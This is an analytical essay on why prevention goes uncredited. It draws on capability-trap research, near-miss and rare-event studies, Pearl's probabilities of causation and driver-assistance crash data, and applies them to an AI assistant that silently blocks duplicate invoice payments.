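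This leaves out the output lost later because of the four skipped hours. Suppose each person used to produce 30 units a week in 30 productive hours, and did just enough improvement work to keep capability steady, but without that work capability falls by 1% a month. Output jumps to 36 units when the pressure starts. After a year it is slightly below 32, which is what the two hours of real extra effort would have produced if no improvement work had been skipped. After 19 months it is below 30. By then few managers would blame the pressure they applied a year and a half earlier, because it is easier to conclude that the staff have slacked off again and need more pressure.

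Repenning and Sterman call this a *self-confirming attribution error*. One project manager told them that when his part of a project fell behind, his boss made him phone in every hour until the prototype met its specifications. The team soon solved the problem, which confirmed the boss's belief that he had acted decisively. But its members had already been working around the clock, and the phone calls took up some of their time.

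Workers often make the error harder to discover. People under pressure don't like to admit they can't meet all their targets, so they hide the shortcuts they take. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hid known defects, hoping somebody else's would be discovered first.

The problem is therefore only partly that people don't know what prevention achieved. The managers did notice an improvement, but they credited it to pressure, which was using up the time for prevention.

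### Promoting the people who rescue projects

Repenning and Sterman's 2001 article describes how a company that comes to depend on last-minute rescues rewards the people who carry them out more than the people whose training and maintenance would have made the rescues unnecessary. The article takes its title from an engineer at a car company, who told them, "Nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened." Over time, successful rescuers fill the senior posts and tend to promote people like themselves, which adds another reinforcing loop to the trap. One project leader said he had risen by delivering projects in difficult circumstances.

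The 2002 paper attributes almost the same words to "one manager" and uses them to make a different point. Accounting systems record the materials and labour in a faulty product, so it is easy to work out what a repair will recover. A fault that never occurred is much harder to value. The two explanations are compatible, but they would call for different remedies. Better accounts might help with the accounting problem, but a company led by former rescuers might not pay much attention to them.

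The word "nobody" rests on what people said in interviews, and neither paper counts promotions or compares the careers of people who prevent problems with those of people who fix them. The 2002 paper also contains something close to a counterexample, in which the head of manufacturing in a division of a US car maker led a programme to shorten the time products spent in the factories. Between 1988 and 1995 the average fell from about 15 days to less than one. This freed so much floor space that the division no longer needed two of the five new plants it had planned, and the company promoted him.

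His success was easier to see than most prevention because the factories had been slow before, so everyone could compare the new times with the old ones. The two plants are a better example of something that never happened, but they could still count in his favour because the company already had written plans to build them.

### How much the case studies can establish

Repenning and Sterman based the 2001 article on simulation models and more than a dozen case studies in industries such as telecommunications, chemicals, oil and cars. For the 2002 paper, Repenning conducted 64 interviews with 56 people in the car maker's division. The research team had deliberately looked for programmes that were dramatic successes or failures. Studying such cases is a good way to find out how a mechanism works, but it can't show how often prevention goes uncredited. The paper's stated limitations are that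 it covers only two programmes in one organisation and that people's memories may be influenced by how the programmes turned out. The simulations show that the loops are enough to produce the pattern, but they describe a hypothetical process.

Later work has not settled how common the trap is. In *The Capability Trap*, Landry and Sterman look for it in bridges, foster care, prisons and hospitals. They present its spread beyond industry as a hypothesis and say they do not offer definitive evidence for each case. *Designing sustainability programs to avoid and escape the capability trap* describes earlier research as mostly case analysis meant to identify and explain the mechanism.

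In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it was spending 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, while its plants were running 10–15% less of the time. A team built a simulation of the problem and turned it into a game in which employees ran an imaginary plant. Players who invested in planned maintenance saw costs rise and running time fall before both improved.

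In the real plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, the average time between pump failures rose by 12% with each doubling of operating experience, compared with 5% in 23 similar plants that hadn't. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% in the plants that adopted it and rose by 7% in the others. Repenning and Sterman don't say how the plants came to adopt the programme, so the adopters may have been keener plants that would have improved faster anyway. The figures are decent evidence that prevention was worth paying for, but they don't measure whether anyone got credit for it.

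A member of the Du Pont team predicted that once the problems went down, the company would take people away and the problems would come back. Company-wide cost cuts soon removed many staff and limited the programme's growth. That fits the prediction, though the company might have made such large cuts however much credit the programme received.

BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the same game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers kept going because they had seen this happen in the game. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. One team's members had known for eight years how to stop the refinery burning off butane. They did it in two weeks for $5,000, which saved $1.5 million a year. BP tried to sell the refinery in 1996, found no acceptable buyer and announced that it would close it, but sold it in 1998. The local newspaper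 described the refinery as rescued in its headline.

The Lima figures suggest that prevention can earn credit when failures were frequent beforehand. Nobody could have shown that a particular pump would otherwise have failed on a particular day in 1998, but there had been hundreds of failures a year, so the fall was hard to miss. A business owner who might receive one duplicate invoice in several years has too few failures to make such a comparison.

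### When initiative earns credit

Some employees do get credit for acting on their own initiative. *Getting credit for proactive behavior* (Grant, Parker and Collins, 2009) examined when four kinds of initiative led to better overall performance evaluations: speaking up, drawing attention to an issue, taking charge, and helping before being asked. It studied 103 managers and their direct supervisors, and then 55 firefighters and their platoon supervisors.

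They proposed that supervisors in effect ask themselves why the employee did it. Someone who plainly cares about other people, or who isn't usually anxious or irritable, will seem to be acting for good reasons. Someone without these qualities may seem to be acting out of self-interest or frustration. In both groups, initiative was more strongly linked to good evaluations when employees expressed strong concern for others or little negative emotion. The same helpful act can therefore earn different amounts of credit depending on the motives a supervisor infers, and the same problem arises when an assistant reports its own successes.

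Credit for initiative also depends on the supervisor. Fuller, Marler and colleagues (2015), in *Leader reactions to follower proactive behavior*, hypothesised that whether leaders reward or punish initiative depends on how responsible they feel for bringing about constructive change. *Contextualizing leaders' interpretations of proactive followership* (2016) cites their work for the claim that employees who show initiative are likely to get better evaluations from leaders who feel this responsibility. A plausible reason is that such a leader sees the employee as helping with the leader's own job, while a leader who doesn't feel responsible may see only someone acting without instructions.

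*Contextualizing leaders' interpretations* found that whether leaders welcomed initiative also depended on the presence of outsiders, how far a decision had progressed, the suitability of the issue, and how well the leader and employee got on. It also points out that employees who act without permission take a risk, since the leader has power over them.

These findings count against the word "nobody", but they don't refute Repenning and Sterman's account, because initiative and prevention only partly overlap. Speaking up is addressed to somebody, so the supervisor can hardly miss it. Helping before being asked is the closest of the four to an unasked action, but the colleague who receives the help will usually notice it. The studies show that supervisors can value initiative they know about. To get credit for quietly replacing a worn seal before a pump fails, a mechanic needs the supervisor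 to know about both the replacement and the failure it prevented.

### From employees to assistants

None of this research was about AI assistants, so applying it to them is an inference. Some parts carry over more easily than others. Visible results attract attention in both settings, and it is just as hard to value something that never happened.

The competition for time partly applies to AI assistants too. An assistant has no free time to lose, but checking for an earlier payment takes computing time and may make the user wait. If its maker sets a target for faster responses, removing the check will help to meet it. Suppose the average payment task drops from 60 seconds to 40, with 5 seconds saved by better software and 15 by skipping the check. A maker who credited the whole saving to better software would overestimate its effect fourfold. Unlike the managers in the six-hour example,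 the maker could look at detailed records of what the program did, if it kept them.

Capability can erode too, because suppliers change the layout of their invoices and banks change their systems, so somebody has to keep updating the check. Engineers have to fit those updates in alongside work on new features. This part of the comparison fits most closely, because the people in the trap would be employees of a company. Repenning and Sterman mention a software engineer who skips documentation to finish a project on time and later has to spend time fixing the bugs that result.

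An assistant has no career, so the nearest equivalent to promotion is its maker's choice of which features to keep and which behaviour to encourage in the next version. If that choice is based largely on ratings and usage, the maker could favour visible help over prevention, just as companies favour rescuers. That reliance on ratings and usage is an assumption here, and Repenning and Sterman's work gives no evidence about it.

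The earlier example of 100,000 users shows how the bias could arise. The duplicate check saves 200 of them £1,200 each in a year, or £240,000 in total. Suppose it also wrongly holds a genuine payment for 1,000 users. That is £240 saved for every payment wrongly held, which many people would consider worthwhile. But if the assistant prevents losses silently, the 1,000 users whose payments were held have a reason to rate it poorly, while the 200 who were saved money have no reason to rate it well. The check would then only lower the assistant's ratings, and the maker would improve them by removing it.

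The maker might then build a feature that spots a duplicate payment on the bank statement and drafts a refund request. Users would see the mistake and watch the assistant help fix it, and some would probably be very grateful. This feature could easily earn better ratings than the check it replaced, even though users would be worse off, because each would be without £1,200 until the supplier paid it back.

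The findings about supervisors are harder to transfer. An owner trying to get messy accounts in order might welcome unasked holds, as leaders who feel responsible for change seem to welcome initiative, but that is a guess. The balance of power is similar in that the user can stop the assistant's initiative. But a supervisor who dislikes an employee's initiative may grumble and still learn later that it was useful, while a user who switches off automatic holds gives the assistant no further chance to show that they were useful.

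In their 2002 paper, Repenning and Sterman also predict where the trap is most likely. The risk grows when prevention takes longer to pay off, when more other things change in the meantime, and when people and machines have less time to spare. They use this to explain why the manufacturing programme worked while a later programme in product development, under the same executive, achieved few of its aims. A product took less than a month to go through the factory, so the first results came quickly and there was little doubt about what had caused them. A development project took over three years. (The second programme had other handicaps, including computers that couldn't run the new design software.)

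By this reasoning, the maker of an assistant is in a much better position than any single user to learn what prevention is worth. Suppose the maker removed the check for duplicate invoices, and 1 user in 500 lost money to a duplicate each year. The average user could go centuries without a loss, but 100,000 users together would have about four a week. The maker could notice within a month if users reported the losses and somebody connected them with the missing check. Neither might happen, because each user did ask the assistant to pay the invoice and may well blame the supplier or themselves.

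## Why an uneventful day is weak evidence of prevention

Even a completely fair-minded user can learn little about prevention from a day on which nothing went wrong. A single user has only their own days to go on, and most of those would have been uneventful without the assistant too, so users who overlook prevention may not be at fault.

### The probability of prevention on a quiet day

Suppose that some kind of problem strikes on 5% of days without the assistant and on 1% of days with it. These figures are invented, but they describe a very good assistant, one that removes four fifths of the trouble. Call a day *quiet* if the problem doesn't occur. Over 1,000 days with the assistant switched on, we would expect this:

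| Days in 1,000 | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Problem | Problem |
| 40 | Problem | Quiet |
| 950 | Quiet | Quiet |

The user experiences 990 quiet days and can't tell the 40 that contained a prevented problem from the 950 that didn't. The chance that a given quiet day contained one is 40/990, or about 4%.

To put this in general terms, let $H_0$ be 1 if the problem would occur on a given day without the assistant and 0 if it wouldn't, and let $H_1$ record the same thing for that day with the assistant. Write $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the probabilities that each equals 1. Then the probability of prevention is

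$$P(H_0 = 1 \mid H_1 = 0) = \frac{P(H_0 = 1, H_1 = 0)}{P(H_1 = 0)} = \frac{p_0 - p_1}{1 - p_1} = \frac{0.05 - 0.01}{0.99} \approx 0.04.$$

Here, "the assistant acted" means only that it was switched on and checking, because that is all a user knows when they hear nothing from it.

Improving the assistant hardly changes the result. If it prevented every problem, $p_1$ would be zero, but the probability would rise only to 5%, because the problem would occur on just 5% of days without the assistant.

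The calculation makes two assumptions. The first is that days with the assistant are otherwise like days without it. Suppose the owner switches it on only at the end of the month, when invoices pile up and the problem would occur on 20% of days if nobody were checking. The 5% rate that the owner observes on slack days is then the wrong comparison, and the true probability of prevention on a busy day when no problem occurs is 0.19/0.99, or about 19%. A trial that switches the assistant on and off at random avoids this error.

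The second assumption is that the assistant never causes the problem. The derivation needs this to get $p_0 - p_1$ in the numerator, because it guarantees that the 10 bad days in the table would have been bad anyway. If the assistant caused the problem on all 10 of those days, it must have prevented the problem on all 50 days when it would otherwise have occurred, and the probability would be 50/990. Without this assumption, then, the answer changes only from about 4% to a range of about 4% to 5%.

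### Pearl's probability of necessity

The same quantity is familiar from work on causation by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His *probability of necessity* is, as *Answering Causal Queries at Layer 3 with DiscoSCMs* (2023) puts it in words, the probability that one event would not have occurred without another, given that both did occur. The paper notes that lawsuits often turn on it, for instance when a court must decide whether a defendant's act was needed for the harm. In the present case, the first event is the quiet day and the second is the assistant's being on:

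$$PN = P(\text{not quiet without the assistant} \mid \text{assistant on, quiet}).$$

Tian and Pearl (2013) showed in *Probabilities of Causation* that data usually confine this probability to a range. The range can shrink to a single number under assumptions like the two above, which they call *exogeneity* and *monotonicity*. More recent work keeps Pearl's definitions but narrows the range in other ways. For example, *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete knowledge of what causes what.

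Pearl also defined a *probability of sufficiency*, which starts from the opposite situation. Given that the assistant was off and the problem struck, it is the probability that the day would have been quiet with the assistant on. Of every 50 such days, the assistant would have saved 40:

$$PS = \frac{p_0 - p_1}{p_0} = \frac{0.04}{0.05} = 80\%.$$

So the same assistant gets 4% on a quiet day with the feature on and 80% on a bad day with the feature off. An owner who has just paid an invoice twice after switching off the holds has good reason to think they would have helped. A month earlier, when the holds were on and nothing was going wrong, the owner had almost no reason to think they had helped on any particular day.

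### How quickly quiet days add up

The owner may care less about a particular day than about whether the assistant works at all. Evidence for that does accumulate, though slowly. Suppose the owner is considering two hypotheses, that the assistant works as described and that it does nothing. A quiet day has a probability of 0.99 on the first and 0.95 on the second. By Bayes' rule, each quiet day multiplies the odds in the assistant's favour by

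$$\frac{0.99}{0.95} \approx 1.04.$$

Starting from even odds, the owner needs 73 quiet days in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%, that the assistant works. Even a working assistant has a 1% chance of a problem each day, so its chance of getting through all 73 days without one is about 48%.

A day with a problem has a probability of 0.01 if the assistant works and 0.05 if it does nothing, so one such day divides the odds that the assistant works by five. That cancels the evidence from about 39 quiet days. An owner who loses more than a month's worth of confidence after one failure is therefore reasoning correctly. Much of the imbalance between silent success and visible failure can be explained without psychological bias.

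The imbalance isn't unfair to the assistant either, because problems are rare when it works. Over 100 typical days, a working assistant has 99 quiet days and one problem, which puts the odds at about 12 to 1 in favour of its working. An assistant that does nothing has five problems in the same period, which puts the odds at about 62 to 1 against its working. An owner who lets one failure cancel 200 quiet days is giving that failure more weight than the calculation supports.

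The wait is absurdly long for rarer problems. In the earlier example, the check for duplicate invoices saved 1 user in 500 from a loss each year. Even if the check never missed a duplicate, a user whose only evidence was the absence of losses would need about 1,500 uneventful years to reach odds of 20 to 1.

All of this assumes that the owner knows $p_0$, but few do. There is then a third hypothesis, that the assistant does nothing and the problem occurs on only 1% of days anyway. A quiet day has a probability of 0.99 on this hypothesis too, so it leaves the odds between "the assistant works" and "there was never much danger" unchanged. No number of quiet days can distinguish the two, which is why the preparedness paradox is a mistake. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, published by an American association of occupational health specialists, compares most people's experience of safety precautions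 to snapping their fingers to keep elephants away. However many days pass without an elephant, they can't tell from its absence whether the snapping worked or there were never any elephants nearby.

### When the user sees the hazard

An uneventful day is better evidence of prevention when the user can see the danger itself. Suppose a careless supplier sends a duplicate invoice on 10% of days. Without the assistant, half of these invoices would lead to a second payment, and the owner or the bank would catch the rest. With the assistant, only a tenth would lead to a second payment. A duplicate payment therefore occurs on 5% of days without the assistant and 1% with it, as before.

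In 1,000 days there are now 100 with a duplicate invoice, and 90 of those pass without a loss. The assistant prevented a loss on 40 of the 90. On the other 50, something else would have stopped the payment anyway, so any hold was preempted prevention. An owner who sees the duplicate invoice and finds that no money has gone can put the probability of prevention at 40/90, or 44%. On a day without a duplicate, the probability is zero. The 4% estimate averaged both kinds of day because the person making it couldn't tell them apart.

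Statisticians apply the same idea to data. In *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, Kuroki (2012) derived narrower limits on Pearl's probabilities by using *covariates*, which are other facts about each case, such as whether a duplicate invoice arrived that day.

Seeing the hazard helps much less in judging whether the assistant works. Only days with a duplicate invoice carry evidence, so the owner can ignore the rest. Each quiet day with a duplicate multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and six of them are enough to pass 20 to 1. But at one every ten days, six will take about two months to arrive, not much less than the 73 days needed before.

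The owner also has to notice that the invoice is a duplicate. If the assistant reads the inbox and the owner doesn't, the hazard is no longer visible to the owner, and the probability goes back to 4%. The more work an assistant takes over, the fewer hazards the user will come across.

### Learning from something that isn't there

The calculations so far assume an observer who counts quiet days exactly and weighs each one correctly, but real users do neither. Some psychological research suggests that users will learn even less from quiet days than this observer would, although the findings don't all apply equally well to AI assistants.

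Animals find it harder to learn from a missing feature than from one that is present, which psychologists call the *feature-positive effect*. Around 1970, Jenkins and Sainsbury trained pigeons with a lighted key that appeared on every trial. For one group, a black dot on the key marked the trials that led to a reward. For the other, the dot marked the trials that didn't, so the pigeons had to learn that the reward came when the dot was missing. The first group learned to tell the trials apart much better.

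The dot was equally informative in both arrangements, so a perfect learner would have done equally well in both. The difference between the groups is therefore a real bias, unlike the slow growth of the odds. An owner learning from a debit that never appears on the statement is roughly in the second group's position, but with less to go on. The pigeons had seen the dot on other trials and could in principle notice when it was gone, whereas the owner may never have seen a duplicate payment. The result is only a hint about how people read bank statements, since it comes from pigeons pecking at keys.

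### Rare losses and small samples

Research on how people learn about rare events fits the case better, because the assistant protects against rare losses. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between two gambles. Half of them, the description group, read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half, the experience group, saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, one for each gamble. Each click drew a payoff from that button's gamble, and they could click as often as they liked before making one choice for real money. Twenty-five people in each group faced each of the six problems.

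One problem resembled deciding whether to buy insurance. People chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the description, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had learned by clicking. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. All six differences were in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight, though one could have been due to chance.

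Hertwig and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people look at very few cases. The median participant clicked only 15 times per problem, across both buttons, and in a sample that small, a rare event tends to turn up less often than its probability suggests. For example, if 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of some event, about 392 will see it once or never, 285 exactly twice, and 323 more often. In the experiment, 78% of samples contained the rare event less often than expected. In one problem, 18 of the 25 participants never saw it.

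A user who tries going without the assistant for a while can also be misled by a lack of problems. If the problem occurs on 5% of days, a trial of 20 working days has a 36% chance of passing without it, and the user might well conclude that they didn't need the assistant.

The second explanation is *recency*, the tendency to give the latest outcomes more weight than earlier ones. Hertwig and colleagues split each participant's draws in half and predicted the final choice from the average payoffs in each half. The first half predicted 59% of choices correctly and the second half 75%. Recency would make people underweight rare events even after very many draws, because a rare event probably hasn't happened lately.

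Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, report an objection by Fox and Hadar that the gap between the groups comes from sampling error. On that view, participants responded reasonably to unrepresentative samples, and the result closely resembles what the arithmetic above shows. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error doesn't explain the whole gap. The insurance-like problem gives the objection some support. All 12 participants who experienced the large loss less often than expected went on to gamble, but only 6 of the 13 who experienced it at least as often as expected did. That proportion is not far from the 36% who gambled among those who read the description, but 13 people are too few for the comparison to settle much.

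A user who remembers only a short run of quiet days will tend to treat a rare loss as even rarer than it is, and so undervalue whatever guards against it. But the assistant's own failures are also rare, so a user who has never seen one may trust the assistant more than it deserves. Just after the first failure, the same user may trust it too little, because recent events weigh so heavily. Underweighting rare events therefore doesn't always lead users to undervalue the assistant. Until something goes wrong, it should make them complacent about both the danger and the chance that the assistant will fail.

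### Near misses

Some quiet days include a visible scare, such as a storm that turns away at the last moment. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley have found that people often draw the wrong lesson from these near misses. In the first study of *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants, including students and people who worked for NASA, rated a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, failure, or a near miss that only luck had kept from becoming a failure. They rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and both differently from the one who failed.

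In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on past failures but gave only some people an extra paragraph about near misses. Those who read it chose a riskier option. They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The effect therefore seems to go beyond treating an earlier escape as some evidence that the danger is small. Such evidence, like that from a quiet day, works only by changing the estimate.

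In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that a near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. People who see a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risks, while those who see a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different amounts of real expertise. In her article *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the first kind of near miss *resilient* and the second *vulnerable*.

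*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports a later experiment on why harmless near misses are so reassuring. Some participants facing a hurricane threat learned of an earlier near miss that had done no damage. They were less likely to protect themselves than people who had heard nothing about earlier storms or people who had heard about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. Their general appetite for risk was the same, but they were more optimistic, which helped to explain their choices.

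AIHA's article calls the research unequivocal that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. That slightly overstates the evidence. Dillon herself describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two real hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later, the false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions whether to leave. Most of the experiments described here concern hypothetical decisions, and people facing a real storm have much more to consider.

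This work is also hard to apply to an assistant, because Tinsley and colleagues define near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance, and explicitly exclude cases where someone's last-minute efforts averted a crisis. A successful hold is one of those efforts, but the owner may not know that. Suppose the owner finds a duplicate invoice on Thursday, checks the account, and sees that the second £1,200 never left. Without any sign of the hold, this looks like luck, or like proof that the bank and the supplier sort these things out between them. If the owner reads it that way, the invoice becomes a resilient near miss, and the owner may feel less need for duplicate checks on one of the few days when the evidence supported them.

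The opposite reading ("I nearly paid that twice") would make the owner more careful but wouldn't necessarily lead them to credit the assistant. Near-miss research measures how people judge the danger and what precautions they take. An owner who takes the danger seriously might keep the automatic holds on or check every invoice by hand.

### Organisations that expect trouble

*High-reliability organisations* do dangerous work and depend on avoiding serious failures, so they have to learn from uneventful periods rather than from disasters. In the interview *Sense and Reliability* (2003), the organisational psychologist Karl Weick gives the examples of a nuclear power plant, an aircraft carrier and a team of air traffic controllers. A shift in a control tower is uneventful because controllers constantly move aircraft apart long before they come close to each other, but passengers see only that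 their flight landed.

AHRQ PSNet's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), a summary on a US government patient safety site, describes an earlier article in which Weick drew on air traffic control and NASA. He argued that as technology grows more complex and more prone to accidents, the people running it have to become complex enough to match. He recommended better communication, suitable delegation of responsibility, and praise for reliability.

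The last recommendation is harder to follow than it sounds. If managers praise a team just because nothing went wrong, they will also praise teams that were lucky, as Dillon and Tinsley's participants did with the project manager. Managers, like the mechanic's supervisor, need to know about both the hazard and the response. Controllers and their supervisors can often see both, because the conflicting flight paths are on their screens. AIHA's article adds that safety professionals are almost the only people who routinely treat near misses as warnings before anything bad has happened.

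An owner who has delegated the invoices is unlikely to notice two conflicting payments, because they may have existed for only a few seconds in a queue the owner never opens.

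## How often users notice what a system averted

The *noticing rate* is the share of averted problems that the user learns about. If an assistant averts $N$ problems and the user learns of $K$ of them, the rate is $K/N$. A researcher can find $K$ by asking the user, but not $N$, because $N$ includes problems that nobody saw.

The assistant's own records don't give $N$ directly, because they list actions, some of which averted nothing. Suppose the records for many owners show 100 held payments, of which 40 were duplicates and 60 were genuine invoices. The owners noticed 6 of the held duplicates, and they noticed 24 of the held genuine invoices because suppliers complained. Counting the mistaken holds along with the successful ones gives a noticing rate of 30% (30 of 100), twice the true rate of 15% (6 of 40).

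When users list the moments when they want help, they tend to leave out the needs they overlooked, which are the ones that matter here. Before rating the ProAgent glasses, participants marked the moments in their own recordings when they would have wanted help. Yang and colleagues point out that a person might not mark a need for a reminder to get up after sitting too long, yet find the reminder reasonable when it appears.

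### Planting the problems

A researcher can get around this by planting the problems, and so know $N$ even if participants notice none of them. Participants do a realistic task with an assistant, such as a morning's bookkeeping with test accounts, in which the researcher has hidden faults: a duplicate invoice, a mistyped account number, a payment dated to a bank holiday. The assistant fixes some of these without telling the participants. Afterwards the researcher asks participants what the assistant averted and compares their answers with the list of faults.

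As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the assistant removes 40 planted problems and participants notice 6 of them. The noticing rate is

$$\frac{6}{40} = 15\%.$$

With only 40 problems, the 95% range runs from about 7% to 29%, assuming the problems are independent. If ten people had four problems each, one suspicious person could account for most of the six, and the real uncertainty would be larger.

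The wording of the question matters a great deal. An open question ("did anything nearly go wrong?") misses things that people saw and forgot. A checklist jogs their memories but invites guessing, so the researcher should mix in some problems that never existed. If participants tick a share $h$ of the problems that the assistant removed and a share $f$ of the invented ones, a simple correction for guessing is

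$$\text{noticing rate} \approx \frac{h - f}{1 - f}.$$

Suppose users tick 16 of the 40 removed problems and 12 of 40 invented ones. Correcting for guesses lowers the share they noticed from 40% to (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 14%. This assumes that users who noticed nothing are equally likely to tick either kind, which will be false if the invented problems sound less plausible than the removed ones.

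The researcher also has to decide what counts as noticing. A participant who says "that payment seemed to take a while" noticed the hold, but not the duplicate. Someone who says "it stopped me paying them twice" noticed the averted problem. Only the latter belongs in $K$. The questions should come once, at the end, because anyone who has answered them will start looking for faults. And some participants should do the task with the faults left in, since a fault that everyone catches unaided was never going to cause a loss. (Trials that withhold the action are useful for other purposes too.)

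Even a careful experiment of this kind might not show how often users notice averted problems in ordinary life. Participants who know they are in a study expect tricks, and four faults in a morning is far more than most bookkeepers see. Both should make participants notice more often. But people don't worry much about test money, which should make them notice less often, so the measured rate could be too high or too low.

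### Typing errors and spam

An experiment by the psychologists Logan and Crump comes fairly close to this design, though they were studying how typists detect their own mistakes. While people typed, the computer silently corrected some of their errors and inserted errors into some correctly typed words. According to National Geographic's *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing*, the great majority thought they had typed the corrected words correctly themselves and blamed themselves for the inserted errors. But their typing speed had changed in line with their real mistakes. Logan and Crump's explanation is that two groups of typing skills detect mistakes in different ways.

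At the end, the experimenters asked people whether they had noticed anything about the kind of errors they made, then asked directly whether they had noticed the computer correcting their typing mistakes. Around 20% still reported nothing unusual.

The 20% is a share of people, so it doesn't mean that users noticed 80% of the corrections. A typist who spotted one correction out of fifty would count among those who noticed something. The direct question also revealed the answer, so some people may have agreed with it in hindsight. The more useful finding is that so many people took the corrections for their own work. Users who feel responsible for a good result have no reason to look for another cause.

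Autocorrection on a phone is easier to notice, because the user can watch "teh" become "the". But a fast typist may be looking at the keys, and a correction needs further attention only if it gives the wrong word and has to be undone. Bad corrections would then be overrepresented among the ones users notice, as bad holds were in the invoice example. Logan and Crump's result makes this plausible but doesn't measure it, since their typists were not using a phone and had no reason to expect help.

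A spam filter usually leaves a record in the junk folder, so a researcher could ask people how many dangerous messages the filter caught last week and compare their answers with the folder. The researcher would have to correct the count, because the folder also contains genuine messages and some email services reject the worst messages before they reach any folder. Most people who use email also know generally that the filter catches a lot but couldn't name a single message it caught, so they may value it highly while noticing almost none of what it catches. Without figures for either kind of awareness, spam filters only illustrate the difficulty and can't be used to measure it.

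### Cars that brake and cars that correct a skid

Driver assistance is a better source of numbers, because safety researchers have compared crashes in cars with and without it. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when the car is about to hit something in front. Drivers generally feel it and can usually see the obstacle. Electronic stability control (ESC) detects the start of a skid and corrects it by braking individual wheels or reducing engine power, often without the driver feeling anything distinct.

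Automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control both prevent many crashes. The American motoring organisation AAA, in *Automatic Emergency Braking Performance in the Context of Common Crash Scenarios* (2022), puts the reduction in police-reported rear-end crashes from automatic braking at 50%. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Praises Automatic Rear Braking While Condemning Partially Automated Driving* describes a later comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which covered 17 US states from 2013 to 2022. The comparison found 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes among Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic braking, though the researcher couldn't tell whether drivers had the features switched on. *Effect of ESC (electronic stability control) on tree and pole impacts* cites an American study by Farmer, who found that stability control was associated with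 a 41% lower risk of single-vehicle crashes and a 56% lower risk of fatal ones. Another researcher, Dang, found reductions in single-vehicle crashes of 35% for passenger cars and 67% for sport utility vehicles.

These figures supply an estimate of $N$ without anyone having to see an averted crash. If a system cuts some kind of crash by a fraction $e$, and its owners still have $M$ such crashes, they would have had $M/(1-e)$ without it. So the number averted is

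$$N = \frac{M}{1-e} - M = \frac{e}{1-e}\,M.$$

For the Rogues, $e$ is 0.49 and $N$ is about 0.96$M$, so the system averted almost as many crashes as still occurred. For stability control, $e$ is 0.41, so it averted about seven single-vehicle crashes for every ten that still occurred.

The formula can also be used to check what drivers believe. The Truth About Cars' *Survey Suggests Most Motorists Dig Advanced Driving Aids* (2019) reports a Consumer Reports survey in which 47% of respondents said that forward collision warning, automatic braking or both had helped to prevent a crash. If all of them were correct, the systems averted at least 47 crashes per 100 owners. The Rogue figure implies that the same 100 owners would also have had about 49 front-to-rear crashes despite the system, which is hard to believe.

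The result for lane departure warnings is even stranger. AAA puts the reduction in relevant crashes at 11%, or roughly one prevented for every eight that still happen. In the Consumer Reports survey, 31% of owners found these warnings helpful. If "helpful" meant that the warning had prevented a crash, every 100 owners should also have had about 250 crashes that the warnings didn't prevent.

The comparison is rough because the survey and the crash studies covered different cars, and the crash figures come from police reports, while drivers may have been thinking of small bumps in a car park. "Helped to prevent" is also a weaker claim than "prevented". But the mismatch is large enough to suggest that many respondents heard a warning or felt the car brake and assumed they would otherwise have crashed. They would presumably often have braked in time themselves, which makes the car's action a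 preempted prevention.

Drivers may notice nearly every crash that automatic braking averts and still overestimate how many there were. Suppose the system averted a crash for 5 owners in 100, and all 5 knew it. The noticing rate would be 100%, but of the 47 owners who said it had averted a crash, 42 would be wrong. When users can feel a system act, giving it too much credit may be a bigger problem than failing to notice what it averted.

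### Knowing that the system is there

Drivers who don't know that their car has stability control can't credit it with preventing a crash. A telephone survey covered 1,017 drivers in Quebec and British Columbia whose cars, from the 2006 to 2008 model years, all had the system. Of these drivers, 63% knew their car had it and 23% had never heard of it. PropertyCasualty360 (2018) reports that roughly one in six vehicle owners did not know whether their car had automatic braking.

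The difference between 37% and about 17% is in the direction one would expect if people learn about a system by feeling it act. However, the surveys took place about a decade apart and asked different people about different cars, and carmakers may have advertised automatic braking more. Most owners of either system had probably never needed it in an emergency, so those who knew about it probably learned some other way.

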